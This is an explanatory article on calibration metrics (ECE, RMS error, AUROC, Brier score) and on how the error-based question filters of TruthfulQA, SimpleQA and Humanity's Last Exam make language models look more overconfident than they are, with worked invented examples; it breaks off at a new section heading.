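# How adversarially collected factuality benchmarks bias the measured calibration of language models

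## What calibration is and how it is measured on a set of questions

Calibration is how closely a language model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Researchers measure it as well as accuracy because a model can give a wrong answer in the same assured tone as a right one. To measure it, they use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers for marking the model's responses. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam are three well-known benchmarks for factual and academic questions, and the people who built them used the errors of strong language models to decide which questions to include.

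*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 expert-level questions and reported calibration errors above 70% for every model tested. Some newer models do better, and Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark now lists errors from 20% to 89%. Calibration error depends on the questions as well as the model, so errors on such benchmarks don't by themselves show how far off a chatbot's confidence is in everyday use, such as when someone asks about a recipe or a tax form.

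### Getting a confidence out of a model

A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where the probability runs over questions drawn from some distribution. The condition does not require the model to be good at answering. A model that gets three answers in ten right is calibrated if it gives each of them 30% confidence. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy on a set of questions, and a negative value is underconfidence.

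Guo and colleagues studied image and document classifiers, which assign a probability to each label on a fixed list. A chatbot writes free text, and the companies that run the leading models often withhold the probabilities the models assign to their words. Researchers therefore need other ways to estimate a model's confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tried two on SimpleQA, their benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

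The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. Wei and colleagues prompted the model for its best guess and the percentage chance that the guess is correct. If the output is "Michio Sugeno, 90%", the stated confidence is 90%.

Answer frequency measures confidence without asking the model to state it. Wei and colleagues asked the model the same question 100 times, at a setting that lets the answer vary, and counted how often each answer came back. If the model answers Sugeno 62 times and gives various other names the other 38 times, its most frequent answer is Sugeno, with an answer frequency of 62%.

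As in this invented case, a model can look well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by the other on the same questions. On SimpleQA, stated confidence was well above accuracy for the models that Wei and colleagues tested, but the answer frequency of OpenAI's o1-preview roughly matched its accuracy.

Phan and colleagues used stated confidence. Their prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, and a second language model then marks the answer and extracts the score. If a response contains no score, the second model is instructed to enter 100. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of four-option multiple-choice questions, instead treats a refusal or an unreadable response as a random guess with 25% confidence. A model that often leaves the score out of its wrong answers will look far more overconfident under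 the first convention.

### The calibration plot and the two errors

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark, a researcher can draw a calibration plot. The researcher groups the answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it. Guo and colleagues caution that the plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a reader cannot tell whether a point far from the diagonal represents a few answers or thousands.

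Here are ten invented answers from one model:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right |
| 4 | 90% | wrong |
| 5 | 70% | right |
| 6 | 70% | wrong |
| 7 | 70% | wrong |
| 8 | 70% | wrong |
| 9 | 40% | right |
| 10 | 40% | wrong |

With one bin for each level of confidence, the plot has three points:

| Mean confidence in bin | Number of answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
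|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 75% | +15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 25% | +45 points |
| 40% | 2 | 50% | −10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size. For $n$ answers in all and $n_b$ answers in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|.$$

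On the ten answers this gives 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 45 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points.

The errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam come from a different formula. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, define the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

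$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr)^2}.$$

The same ten answers give √(0.4 × 225 + 0.4 × 2025 + 0.2 × 100) = √920, or about 30 points. Squaring makes large gaps count for more, so the 70% bin alone contributes 810 of the 920. Phan and colleagues took their code for calculating this error from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training image classifiers.

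### A floor under both errors

Mean confidence over the ten answers is 72% and accuracy is 50%, so the model's overconfidence is 22 points. ECE and RMS error both come out higher than that, and they can never come out lower. Write $w_b$ for the share of answers in bin $b$ and $g_b$ for the bin's gap, confidence minus accuracy. Then

$$|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}| = \Bigl|\sum_b w_b\, g_b\Bigr| \le \sum_b w_b\, |g_b| = \text{ECE},$$

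$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\, |g_b| \le \sqrt{\sum_b w_b\, g_b^2} = \text{RMS calibration error}.$$

The first line holds because positive and negative gaps can cancel in a plain sum but not in a sum of absolute values. The second holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove an equivalent result in different notation.

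If a calibrated model has a mean confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70%, both errors are zero. If the questions are then replaced with harder ones, on which the model gets 30% right while its mean confidence stays at 70%, both errors rise to at least 40 points, even though the model hasn't changed. This argument requires the model to start out calibrated or overconfident. If it starts out underconfident, a fall in accuracy at first narrows the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which lowers the minimum possible value of both errors.

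If every bin is overconfident, the gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel, and ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. A model that gets almost everything wrong and states high confidence throughout is close to this case, so its ECE contains hardly any information beyond those two averages. A small difference between the averages is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. Scale Labs describe a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy. Every calibrated model meets that description, but so does a model that is 40 points overconfident on half its answers and 40 points underconfident on the other half.

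The choice of bins changes the errors but not the floor. ECE falls to the floor of 22 points when all ten answers share a single bin and rises to 46 when each answer has its own. Nguyen and O'Connor describe the same effect on real data, where large bins make calibration look better than it should and small bins make it look worse. They call choosing a fair bin size a major unsolved issue.

They recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers, because the confidences of language-processing models tend to cluster near the ends of the scale. The RMS error in *PixMix* follows this method. Stated confidences also cluster, mostly near the top. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from each of three open models, and fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. *Confidence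 Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) keeps ten bins of equal width and adds an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. ECE figures from papers that use different bins are therefore only roughly comparable.

### What a perfect score can hide

A model can have an ECE of zero without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If every confidence in the table of ten answers were replaced with 50%, the model's overall accuracy, all the answers would fall into one bin with 50% confidence and 50% accuracy. ECE and RMS error would both be zero, but the user couldn't tell which five answers to distrust. Wang and colleagues make this point about stated confidence, and *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same warning about using ECE on its own.

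Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) alongside ECE for this reason. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A constant confidence gives 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The ten answers contain 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer and give an AUROC of 0.66. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model could overstate every one of them by 30 points and keep the same AUROC.

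The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It needs no bins, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose it as their main measure. Nguyen and O'Connor describe how it splits into the square of the RMS calibration error and a remainder called refinement, which is small when the answers at each level of confidence are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the ten answers, these parts are 0.092 and 0.200, which add up to a Brier score of 0.292. The constant 50% confidence scores better, at 0.250. The original confidences separated right answers from wrong ones slightly, and the constant doesn't separate them at all, but its improvement in calibration is larger than that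 loss.

### Calibrated on the whole, miscalibrated on a part

Calibration is defined over a distribution of questions. If the distribution changes, a calibrated model can become miscalibrated even though it still gives each question the same answer with the same confidence.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives an example with two kinds of question, academic citations and state capitals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 50 questions of each kind, always with 80% confidence, and gets all 50 capitals and 30 of the citations right. Over all 100 questions, its accuracy is 80% and its expected calibration error is zero. But it is 20 points overconfident on the citations and 20 points underconfident on the capitals. All three results are correct for the same model, each on a different set of questions.

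Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models and found that, on average, they were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia. A model's average overconfidence across several question sets therefore depends on how many questions each set contributes.

Calibration on a set of questions doesn't guarantee calibration on any particular part of the set. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that a model be calibrated within each of many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that an efficient procedure can approximately achieve this for any collection of sufficiently large groups. If the groups are prompt topics and medicine is one of them, as in an example from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026),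 a user can trust the confidences on average across medical questions. The guarantee covers only groups specified beforehand.

A model can also be badly miscalibrated on a small share of questions while its overall calibration error stays low. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much. Similarly, suppose one question in a hundred is of a kind on which a model is 80 points overconfident, and the model is calibrated on the rest. The rare kind then adds at most 0.8 points to the overall ECE. A calibration error of 80% on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore compatible with a very small error on the questions people usually ask a chatbot. Whether the two errors actually differ that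 much depends partly on how the benchmark's questions were chosen.

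## How TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam choose their questions

Benchmark makers started testing questions on models before publishing them because models kept mastering benchmarks sooner. Once every strong model scores near the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates the better models from the worse ones. According to *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), computers took around 15 years to come close to human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 7 years to beat people on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Models beat people on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in less than a year. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that they soon did the same on its harder successor.

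The SimpleQA paper describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two older sets of factual questions, as too easy for today's models. Humanity's Last Exam reports the same problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, citing scores above 90%.

Adversarial collection means testing candidate questions on models and keeping those that the models get wrong. The models used for this test are the filter models, and the retention rule is the condition their answers must meet for a question to be kept. The candidate pool is every question the writers wrote or considered before applying the rule. The evaluated models are those that researchers later score on the finished benchmark, and they may include some of the filter models.

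### Aiming at weaknesses and filtering on errors

Writers can make a question set hard for models without any filter, by targeting the models' weaknesses. For *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions for Quizbowl, a quiz competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues. As the writers typed, they saw the computer's top five guesses and the words that most influenced those guesses. One writer began a question about Johannes Brahms with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system identified Brahms at once. When the writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system guessed Chopin.

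The writers tried to fool the system, but they could give up and submit a question it could answer. The resulting 1,213 questions were therefore shaped by that aim but not filtered by whether the system got them wrong. People did not find them harder than standard questions. Quizbowl players' accuracy was 90% on the new questions and 84% on standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

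Nie and colleagues added a filter. Their task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Paid online workers received a passage and one of these three labels, and wrote a statement to fit the label. One passage reported a journalist's assassination, and the worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste to" him. The passage supports the statement, but the model classified it as left open.

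After each try, the writer saw the probability that the model assigned to each label. The writer continued until the model made an error, for up to five tries in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the writer's label. The test sets contain only statements that the model got wrong and whose labels the checkers confirmed.

The model that filtered the first round therefore scored exactly zero on that round's test set. In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues picked a filter model at random from a group of similar models at each turn. Such models scored around 20% on those rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing.

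A classifier of this kind could score zero because it always gives the same label to the same input. A chatbot's answers can vary between attempts, so a filter model can fail a question during collection and then get it right on a fresh attempt, sampled independently of the first. Filter selection therefore depends partly on luck. Writer selection also changes what the questions are about, and this effect remains when the model is asked again.

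Kiela and colleagues turned the method into Dynabench, a platform where people write examples against current models over many rounds. They preferred adversarial examples because they considered a model's average performance much less interesting than its worst-case performance, which matters when people rely on a system in critical settings. They also acknowledged that the method can produce data that is unnatural or too closely tied to the filter model. They advised combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably collected from natural sources, so that an evaluation covers both the average and the worst case. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam have no such set of ordinary examples.

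### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote all 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* themselves. A model trained to predict human text may learn to repeat false claims that people often make. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, and to test for them they looked for questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One example is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" One model answered that you may develop arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens.

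Lin and colleagues filtered the candidate questions using GPT-3-175B, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with a prompt of unrelated trivia questions. They sampled several answers to each candidate and dropped the questions that the model "consistently answered correctly", so a question could stay even if the model sometimes got it right. This left 437 questions.

TruthfulQA has 437 questions that were filtered by testing them on a model, and 380 that were written later and not tested on it. The writers used what they had learned about the model's weaknesses to write the later questions, which they expected some people and some models to answer falsely. Both groups therefore reflect the writers' choices, but only the first also reflects the model's answers. The paper's main results combine the two groups.

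The published data label the groups "adversarial" and "non-adversarial". Haimes, Wenner and colleagues found in *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the non-adversarial group. This difference does not isolate the filter's effect, because Lin and colleagues wrote the non-adversarial questions later and with more experience. Nobody can now repeat the filtering, because the version of GPT-3 used as the filter is no longer available. Partly for this reason, Haimes and colleagues limited themselves to non-adversarial questions when they set out to write a matching set to test whether models had learned the published ones during training.

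Lin and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as a test of a weakness rather than of performance on a useful task, and they did not find the models' poor results surprising. They caution that the questions resemble real ones but do not come from a deployed system, so the scores may overstate or understate how truthful such a system is. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider the benchmark saturated because its questions now appear in training data.

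### SimpleQA

AI trainers, OpenAI's term for its human annotators, wrote SimpleQA's questions. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. It also had to be answerable as of the end of 2023, and the trainer had to link to a web page that supported the answer. One question is which American television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, and the answer is KVOS-TV.

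While writing each question, the trainer marked answers from four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and had to write a new question if none was incorrect. For most of the collection, all four models were versions of GPT-4 with different release dates. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of them with the older GPT-3.5. This weaker model makes more errors, so easier questions could now pass, which would make the benchmark more useful for comparing small models.

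This rule did not count a refusal as an error. If all four filter models declined to answer a question, the trainer had to abandon it, just as if all four had been right. SimpleQA therefore leaves out such questions even if none of the models knew the answer. This matters for calibration because declining is the right response for a model that recognises it doesn't know.

SimpleQA's later checks assessed the quality of the questions, regardless of whether models could answer them. ChatGPT classifiers flagged problems such as missing units or several possible answers, and the trainers revised the flagged questions. ChatGPT also made light edits to grammar and punctuation. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed that the answer was indisputable and would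 not change over time, and the supporting sources came from at least two different websites. This left 4,326 questions.

Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to be quick to run, easy to mark and hard enough to stay useful for the next few generations of models. They also wanted it to test whether models "know what they know". Because the questions might be hard only for OpenAI's models, they also tested Anthropic's Claude models.

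### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. One question describes a small oval bone embedded in the tendon of a hummingbird's tail muscle and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports.

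Before submitting a question to Humanity's Last Exam, the writer had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. GPT-4o marked the answers. About three quarters of the finished benchmark consists of exact-match questions, which ask for a short answer such as a number or a name. Every model tested had to get these questions wrong. For multiple-choice questions, which have at least five options, one model was allowed to be right.

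To allow for lucky guesses, Phan and colleagues kept multiple-choice questions that at most one model answered correctly. If six models guess independently among five options, the chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so without this allowance the filter would discard about three quarters of the questions that every model has to guess. The chance that at most one is right is 66%, so with the allowance it discards about a third.

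The paper also gives another version of the multiple-choice rule, which requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions agree for text-only questions with five options, because one right answer from six models is below the 20% guessing rate and two are above it. They disagree for five-option questions with an image, because only four models answered these and a single right answer puts their average at 25%.

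Writers could also revise a question after seeing the models' answers. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding answer options. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the filter models and went on to human review. Because writers could resubmit revised questions, the number of attempts is not the number of separate candidate questions.

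Phan and colleagues required more than a model's failure to accept a question. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored submissions in their own fields and suggested improvements, and each question received one to three reviews. In a second round, the organisers and a group of trained reviewers chose the best questions. The reviewers looked for questions that were precise, original, hard to find online and usually of graduate level. The instructions allowed a question below that level if the models could not answer it.

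After the first release, Phan and colleagues again used models to screen the questions, looking for those that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one. They inspected these by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find on the web. The public set now has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

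Humanity's Last Exam is meant to measure the gap between current models and human experts on academic questions with definite answers. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design", because the collection process tries to remove questions that existing models can answer. The models used for filtering still get some questions right on fresh attempts, which Phan and colleagues attribute to chance variation in the models' answers. They decided against filtering more aggressively to remove it. They also warn that small differences between scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

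Humanity's Last Exam argues that a calibrated model should state low confidence because accuracy is low, and it takes the high confidence observed as a sign of hallucination. It does not describe the high calibration errors as partly by design. Its argument assumes that a model can identify questions it will probably get wrong. The filter makes that harder wherever it has kept a question because models mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

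### The three rules side by side

| Part of the benchmark | Filter models | Condition for keeping a question | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, filtered | GPT-3-175B, sampled several times | not consistently right | 437 |
| TruthfulQA, unfiltered | none | none | 380 |
| SimpleQA | four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4 | at least one wrong | 4,326 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, exact-match | six models, or four if there is an image | all wrong | about 1,900 |
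| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice | six models, or four if there is an image | at most one right | about 600 |

If "consistently right" means right every time, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA both keep a question after a single wrong answer. TruthfulQA uses answers from one model, and SimpleQA uses answers from four. Humanity's Last Exam discards an exact-match question after a single right answer.

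Suppose each filter model has the same probability $p$ of answering a given question correctly, independently of the others, and none refuses. The question then passes SimpleQA's rule with probability $1 - p^4$ and the exact-match rule for six models with probability $(1 - p)^6$.

| Chance that each model is right | Chance of passing SimpleQA's rule | Chance of passing the exact-match rule of Humanity's Last Exam |
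|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 94% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 99.99% | 53% |

SimpleQA's rule removes many of the easy questions and keeps nearly all the others. A question that each model gets right nine times out of ten still has about a one in three chance of being accepted. Under the exact-match rule, its chance is one in a million, and even a question that the models nearly always get wrong is rejected almost half the time. Real models differ in strength, so the true chances will not match these figures, but the contrast between the rules does not depend on them.

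The label "adversarial" is a poor guide to how strongly a filter shaped a benchmark. SimpleQA's filter was lenient, so much of the benchmark's difficulty probably comes from the trainers, who had to find facts obscure enough that at least one model would get them wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts wrote very hard questions, and the filter then removed nearly all those that any of the models could answer.

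### Newer sets that filter on errors

Some later benchmarks filter questions that an earlier benchmark had already selected. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, mainly to remove duplicates, correct errors and balance the topics. Where several questions shared a source, it kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, if there was one, and otherwise chose at random. It applied the same preference for hard questions when balancing the topics.

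Correcting the questions and reference answers had made the set easier, so as a last step Haas and colleagues dropped 73 questions that all three models had answered correctly, to leave future models more room to improve. Every question in the final set has passed the original trainers' test on OpenAI models, and many have also passed a second test on models from three companies.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions on facts that many users have shown an interest in, all with answers in Wikipedia. Popular topics tend to be easy for models, so Cheng and colleagues took the least frequent of the eligible topics and then used what they call adversarial sampling against several open-source models to keep only challenging questions. The resulting mix of questions is much harder than the one users actually ask.

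## What selecting on errors does to a well-calibrated model

A filter that keeps the questions a model gets wrong lowers the model's measured accuracy but doesn't necessarily lower its confidence. A model calibrated on the full pool of candidate questions can therefore look overconfident on the finished benchmark. How overconfident it looks depends on how well its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones and how strict the filter is.

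Unless a source is named, the derivations and examples below are original and use invented figures. In each, the same model filters the questions and takes the finished test.

### A model that always repeats its answer

Suppose a model gives the same answer with the same confidence every time it sees a question. It answers 1,000 candidate questions and is perfectly calibrated on them:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
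|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |

Mean confidence and accuracy are both 82%, and ECE is zero. Suppose a benchmark maker keeps only the 180 questions the model got wrong, and the model repeats its wrong answers. Its accuracy is then zero at every level of confidence, while its mean confidence is (30 × 95 + 90 × 70 + 60 × 40) / 180, or 64%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so ECE is also 64 points. The RMS calibration error is 67 points.

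Selecting on errors doesn't change the model or its answers. But as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, every bin has an accuracy of zero on the questions a model gets wrong, so the calibration error is positive even if it is zero on the full set.

The 64% is lower than the 82% for the whole pool because a calibrated model makes more of its errors at low confidence. At confidence $c$, a share $1-c$ of its answers is wrong. If its confidences have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ across the pool, then

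$$\text{mean confidence on errors} = \frac{m - m^2 - s^2}{1-m} = m - \frac{s^2}{1-m}.$$

In the example, $s^2$ is 0.032 and the formula gives 82% minus 18 points, or 64%. A model that gave every question 82% confidence would be just as well calibrated on the pool but 82 points overconfident on its errors, while a calibrated model that used only 0% and 100% would not be overconfident on its errors. Among calibrated models with the same accuracy, then, the calibration error on a set made up only of errors depends on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

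Refusals can make the figure worse. Suppose the model in the example declined the 100 questions on which its confidence was 40%. A filter that doesn't count refusals as errors, like SimpleQA's, would keep only the 120 errors at higher confidence. If the finished test required a best guess on each of them, mean confidence would be 76% instead of 64%, and accuracy would still be zero.

### Keeping some of the right answers

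Most filters let some right answers through. Let $r_1$ be the share of right answers that survive and $r_0$ the share of wrong ones, and suppose both shares are the same at every level of confidence. Out of $n$ answers at confidence $c$, a calibrated model gets $nc$ right and $n(1-c)$ wrong. The filter leaves $r_1 nc$ right answers and $r_0 n(1-c)$ wrong ones, so the odds of being right become

$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} \times \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

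If the filter keeps all the errors and a tenth of the right answers, it multiplies the odds by 0.1 at every level of confidence. At 90% confidence, odds of 9 to 1 in favour become 0.9 to 1, which is an accuracy of 47%. The same filter leaves 262 of the 1,000 questions in the example:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 30 | 66% | 29 points |
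| 70% | 21 | 90 | 19% | 51 points |
| 40% | 4 | 60 | 6% | 34 points |

Accuracy over all 262 questions is 31%, mean confidence is 71%, and ECE is 40 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy is largest in the middle row. If $k = r_1/r_0$, the gap peaks at a confidence of $1/(1+\sqrt{k})$, where it reaches $(1-\sqrt{k})/(1+\sqrt{k})$. For $k = 0.1$, the peak is 52 points at a confidence of 76%.

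This filter barely lowers accuracy at very high confidence. Answers given with 99.9% confidence would still be right 99% of the time after filtering. A calibrated model makes no errors at exactly 100% confidence, so selection can't explain wrong answers at that level unless the model has rounded its confidence up or the answer key is mistaken.

*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) provides a real example of selection without fresh attempts. Li and Huang gave six models 3,000 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for interpreting the date and time of a person's birth. They then dropped 508 questions, including 477 that all six models had answered correctly, and used the stored answers to score the models on the remaining 2,492. Kimi-K3, the top scorer, got 75.6% on this final set. Its score on the full 3,000 is between 78.7% and 79.7%.

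For Kimi-K3, this selection makes $r_1/r_0$ about 0.8. Li and Huang asked only for an answer letter, so they have no confidence data. But if the ratio applied at every confidence level, answers given with 90% confidence would be about 88% accurate. A filter that removes only the questions everyone gets right worsens a strong model's measured calibration only slightly.

### The same selection in statistics

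Statisticians use this kind of selection deliberately. In a case-control study, a researcher collects the cases in which a rare event occurred and only a sample of those in which it didn't. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) applies the method to war. Its data set has 303,814 entries, each for one pair of countries in one year, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. A researcher can keep all the war entries and a small random sample of the others and lose little precision.

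The smaller sample makes war look far too common, but this is easy to correct in logistic regression, which models the logarithm of an event's odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of explanatory variables. Only the constant is wrong. If $\tau$ is the share of events in the population and $\bar{y}$ their share in the sample, King and Zeng subtract

$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right]$$

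from it. They report that epidemiologists usually credit this correction to Prentice and Pyke (1979) and econometricians to Manski and Lerman (1977).

We can treat a right answer as the event. In the 1,000-question example, $\tau$ is 82% and $\bar{y}$ is 31.3%, so the expression equals $\ln 0.1$, the logarithm of the factor by which the filter multiplied the odds of a right answer. Subtracting it from the log odds of the top row's 66% accuracy brings that accuracy back to 95%.

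The correction requires the model's accuracy on the candidate pool. The published counts of attempts and surviving questions for Humanity's Last Exam don't give this accuracy, because they include resubmissions and any of several models could cause a rejection.

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, derive the equivalent formula for probabilities. Their work concerns tasks such as fraud detection, where researchers often discard many of the genuine transactions before training a classifier. If $p$ is the true probability of fraud and $\beta$ the chance that a genuine transaction stays in the data, the probability of fraud in the reduced data is

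$$\frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}.$$

If we substitute errors for fraud and set $p$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the formula gives a 53% chance of error, which matches the 47% accuracy above. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume that whether a case stays in the sample may depend on its class but on nothing else about it. They also point out that the formula never reverses the order of two probabilities.

AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, doesn't change under this kind of selection. The surviving right answers are a random sample of all the right answers, so the distribution of their confidences stays the same, as does the distribution for the wrong answers. In the 1,000-question example, AUROC is 0.79 both before and after the filter removes nine tenths of the right answers. If the filter removes all the right answers, AUROC is undefined.

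The right answers left after a benchmark filter are not a random sample, because the filter is most likely to remove questions that the model nearly always gets right. King and Zeng warn of a similar problem when a researcher compares all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of people who don't have the disease. The two groups also differ in their readiness to seek care and in whether they have found the right specialist, and correcting the constant doesn't remove those differences. A filter that favours hard questions likewise changes which right answers remain, which can change AUROC.

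### When the model answers again

A model may fail a question during collection and answer it correctly later. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly on any one attempt. Suppose the model gives confidence $c$ to a group of questions and is calibrated, so that the average of $p$ over the group is $c$. Let $V$ be the variance of $p$ within the group.

The filter asks each question once and keeps it if the answer is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$. The model then makes a fresh attempt at each kept question and succeeds with probability $p$. With $E$ for the average over the group, accuracy on the kept questions is

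$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \frac{c - E[p^2]}{1-c} = \frac{c - c^2 - V}{1-c} = c - \frac{V}{1-c}.$$

The middle step uses the fact that the average of $p^2$ is $c^2 + V$. Selection therefore makes a calibrated model overconfident by $V/(1-c)$ at this level of confidence. Here are four groups of questions to which a model gives 80% confidence:

| Chance of a right answer | V | Accuracy after selection |
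|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 0 | 80% |
| 90% on half, 70% on half | 0.01 | 75% |
| 100% on half, 60% on half | 0.04 | 60% |
| 100% on four fifths, 0% on one fifth | 0.16 | 0% |

In the first row, all the questions are equally hard for the model, so it fails particular ones only by chance. The kept questions are no harder than the rest, so a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time and the model remains calibrated. In the last row, the model always repeats its answer to a given question. $V$ then takes its largest possible value, $c(1-c)$, and accuracy on the kept questions falls to zero.

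The same variance lowers accuracy more at high confidence, because the formula divides $V$ by $1-c$. A variance of 0.01 lowers accuracy by 2 points at 50% confidence and by 20 points at 95%. Few questions at 95% confidence produce an error, so a small number of hard questions at that level can make up much of what the filter keeps.

A researcher with access to the pool can measure the effect directly by running the model twice. Among questions with confidence $c$, the accuracy after selection is the share of first-attempt errors that the model corrects on the second attempt. It equals $c(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the marks on the two attempts. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the accuracy at every level of confidence.

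Phan and colleagues report that the filter models for Humanity's Last Exam scored low on the finished test. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Some of these correct answers may be to multiple-choice questions that the same model had already answered correctly during collection, since the rule allowed one model to be right. The scores are above zero, as the formula allows, but low enough to show that these models had missed few of the kept questions by bad luck when they would usually get them right.

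### Equal confidence on unequal questions

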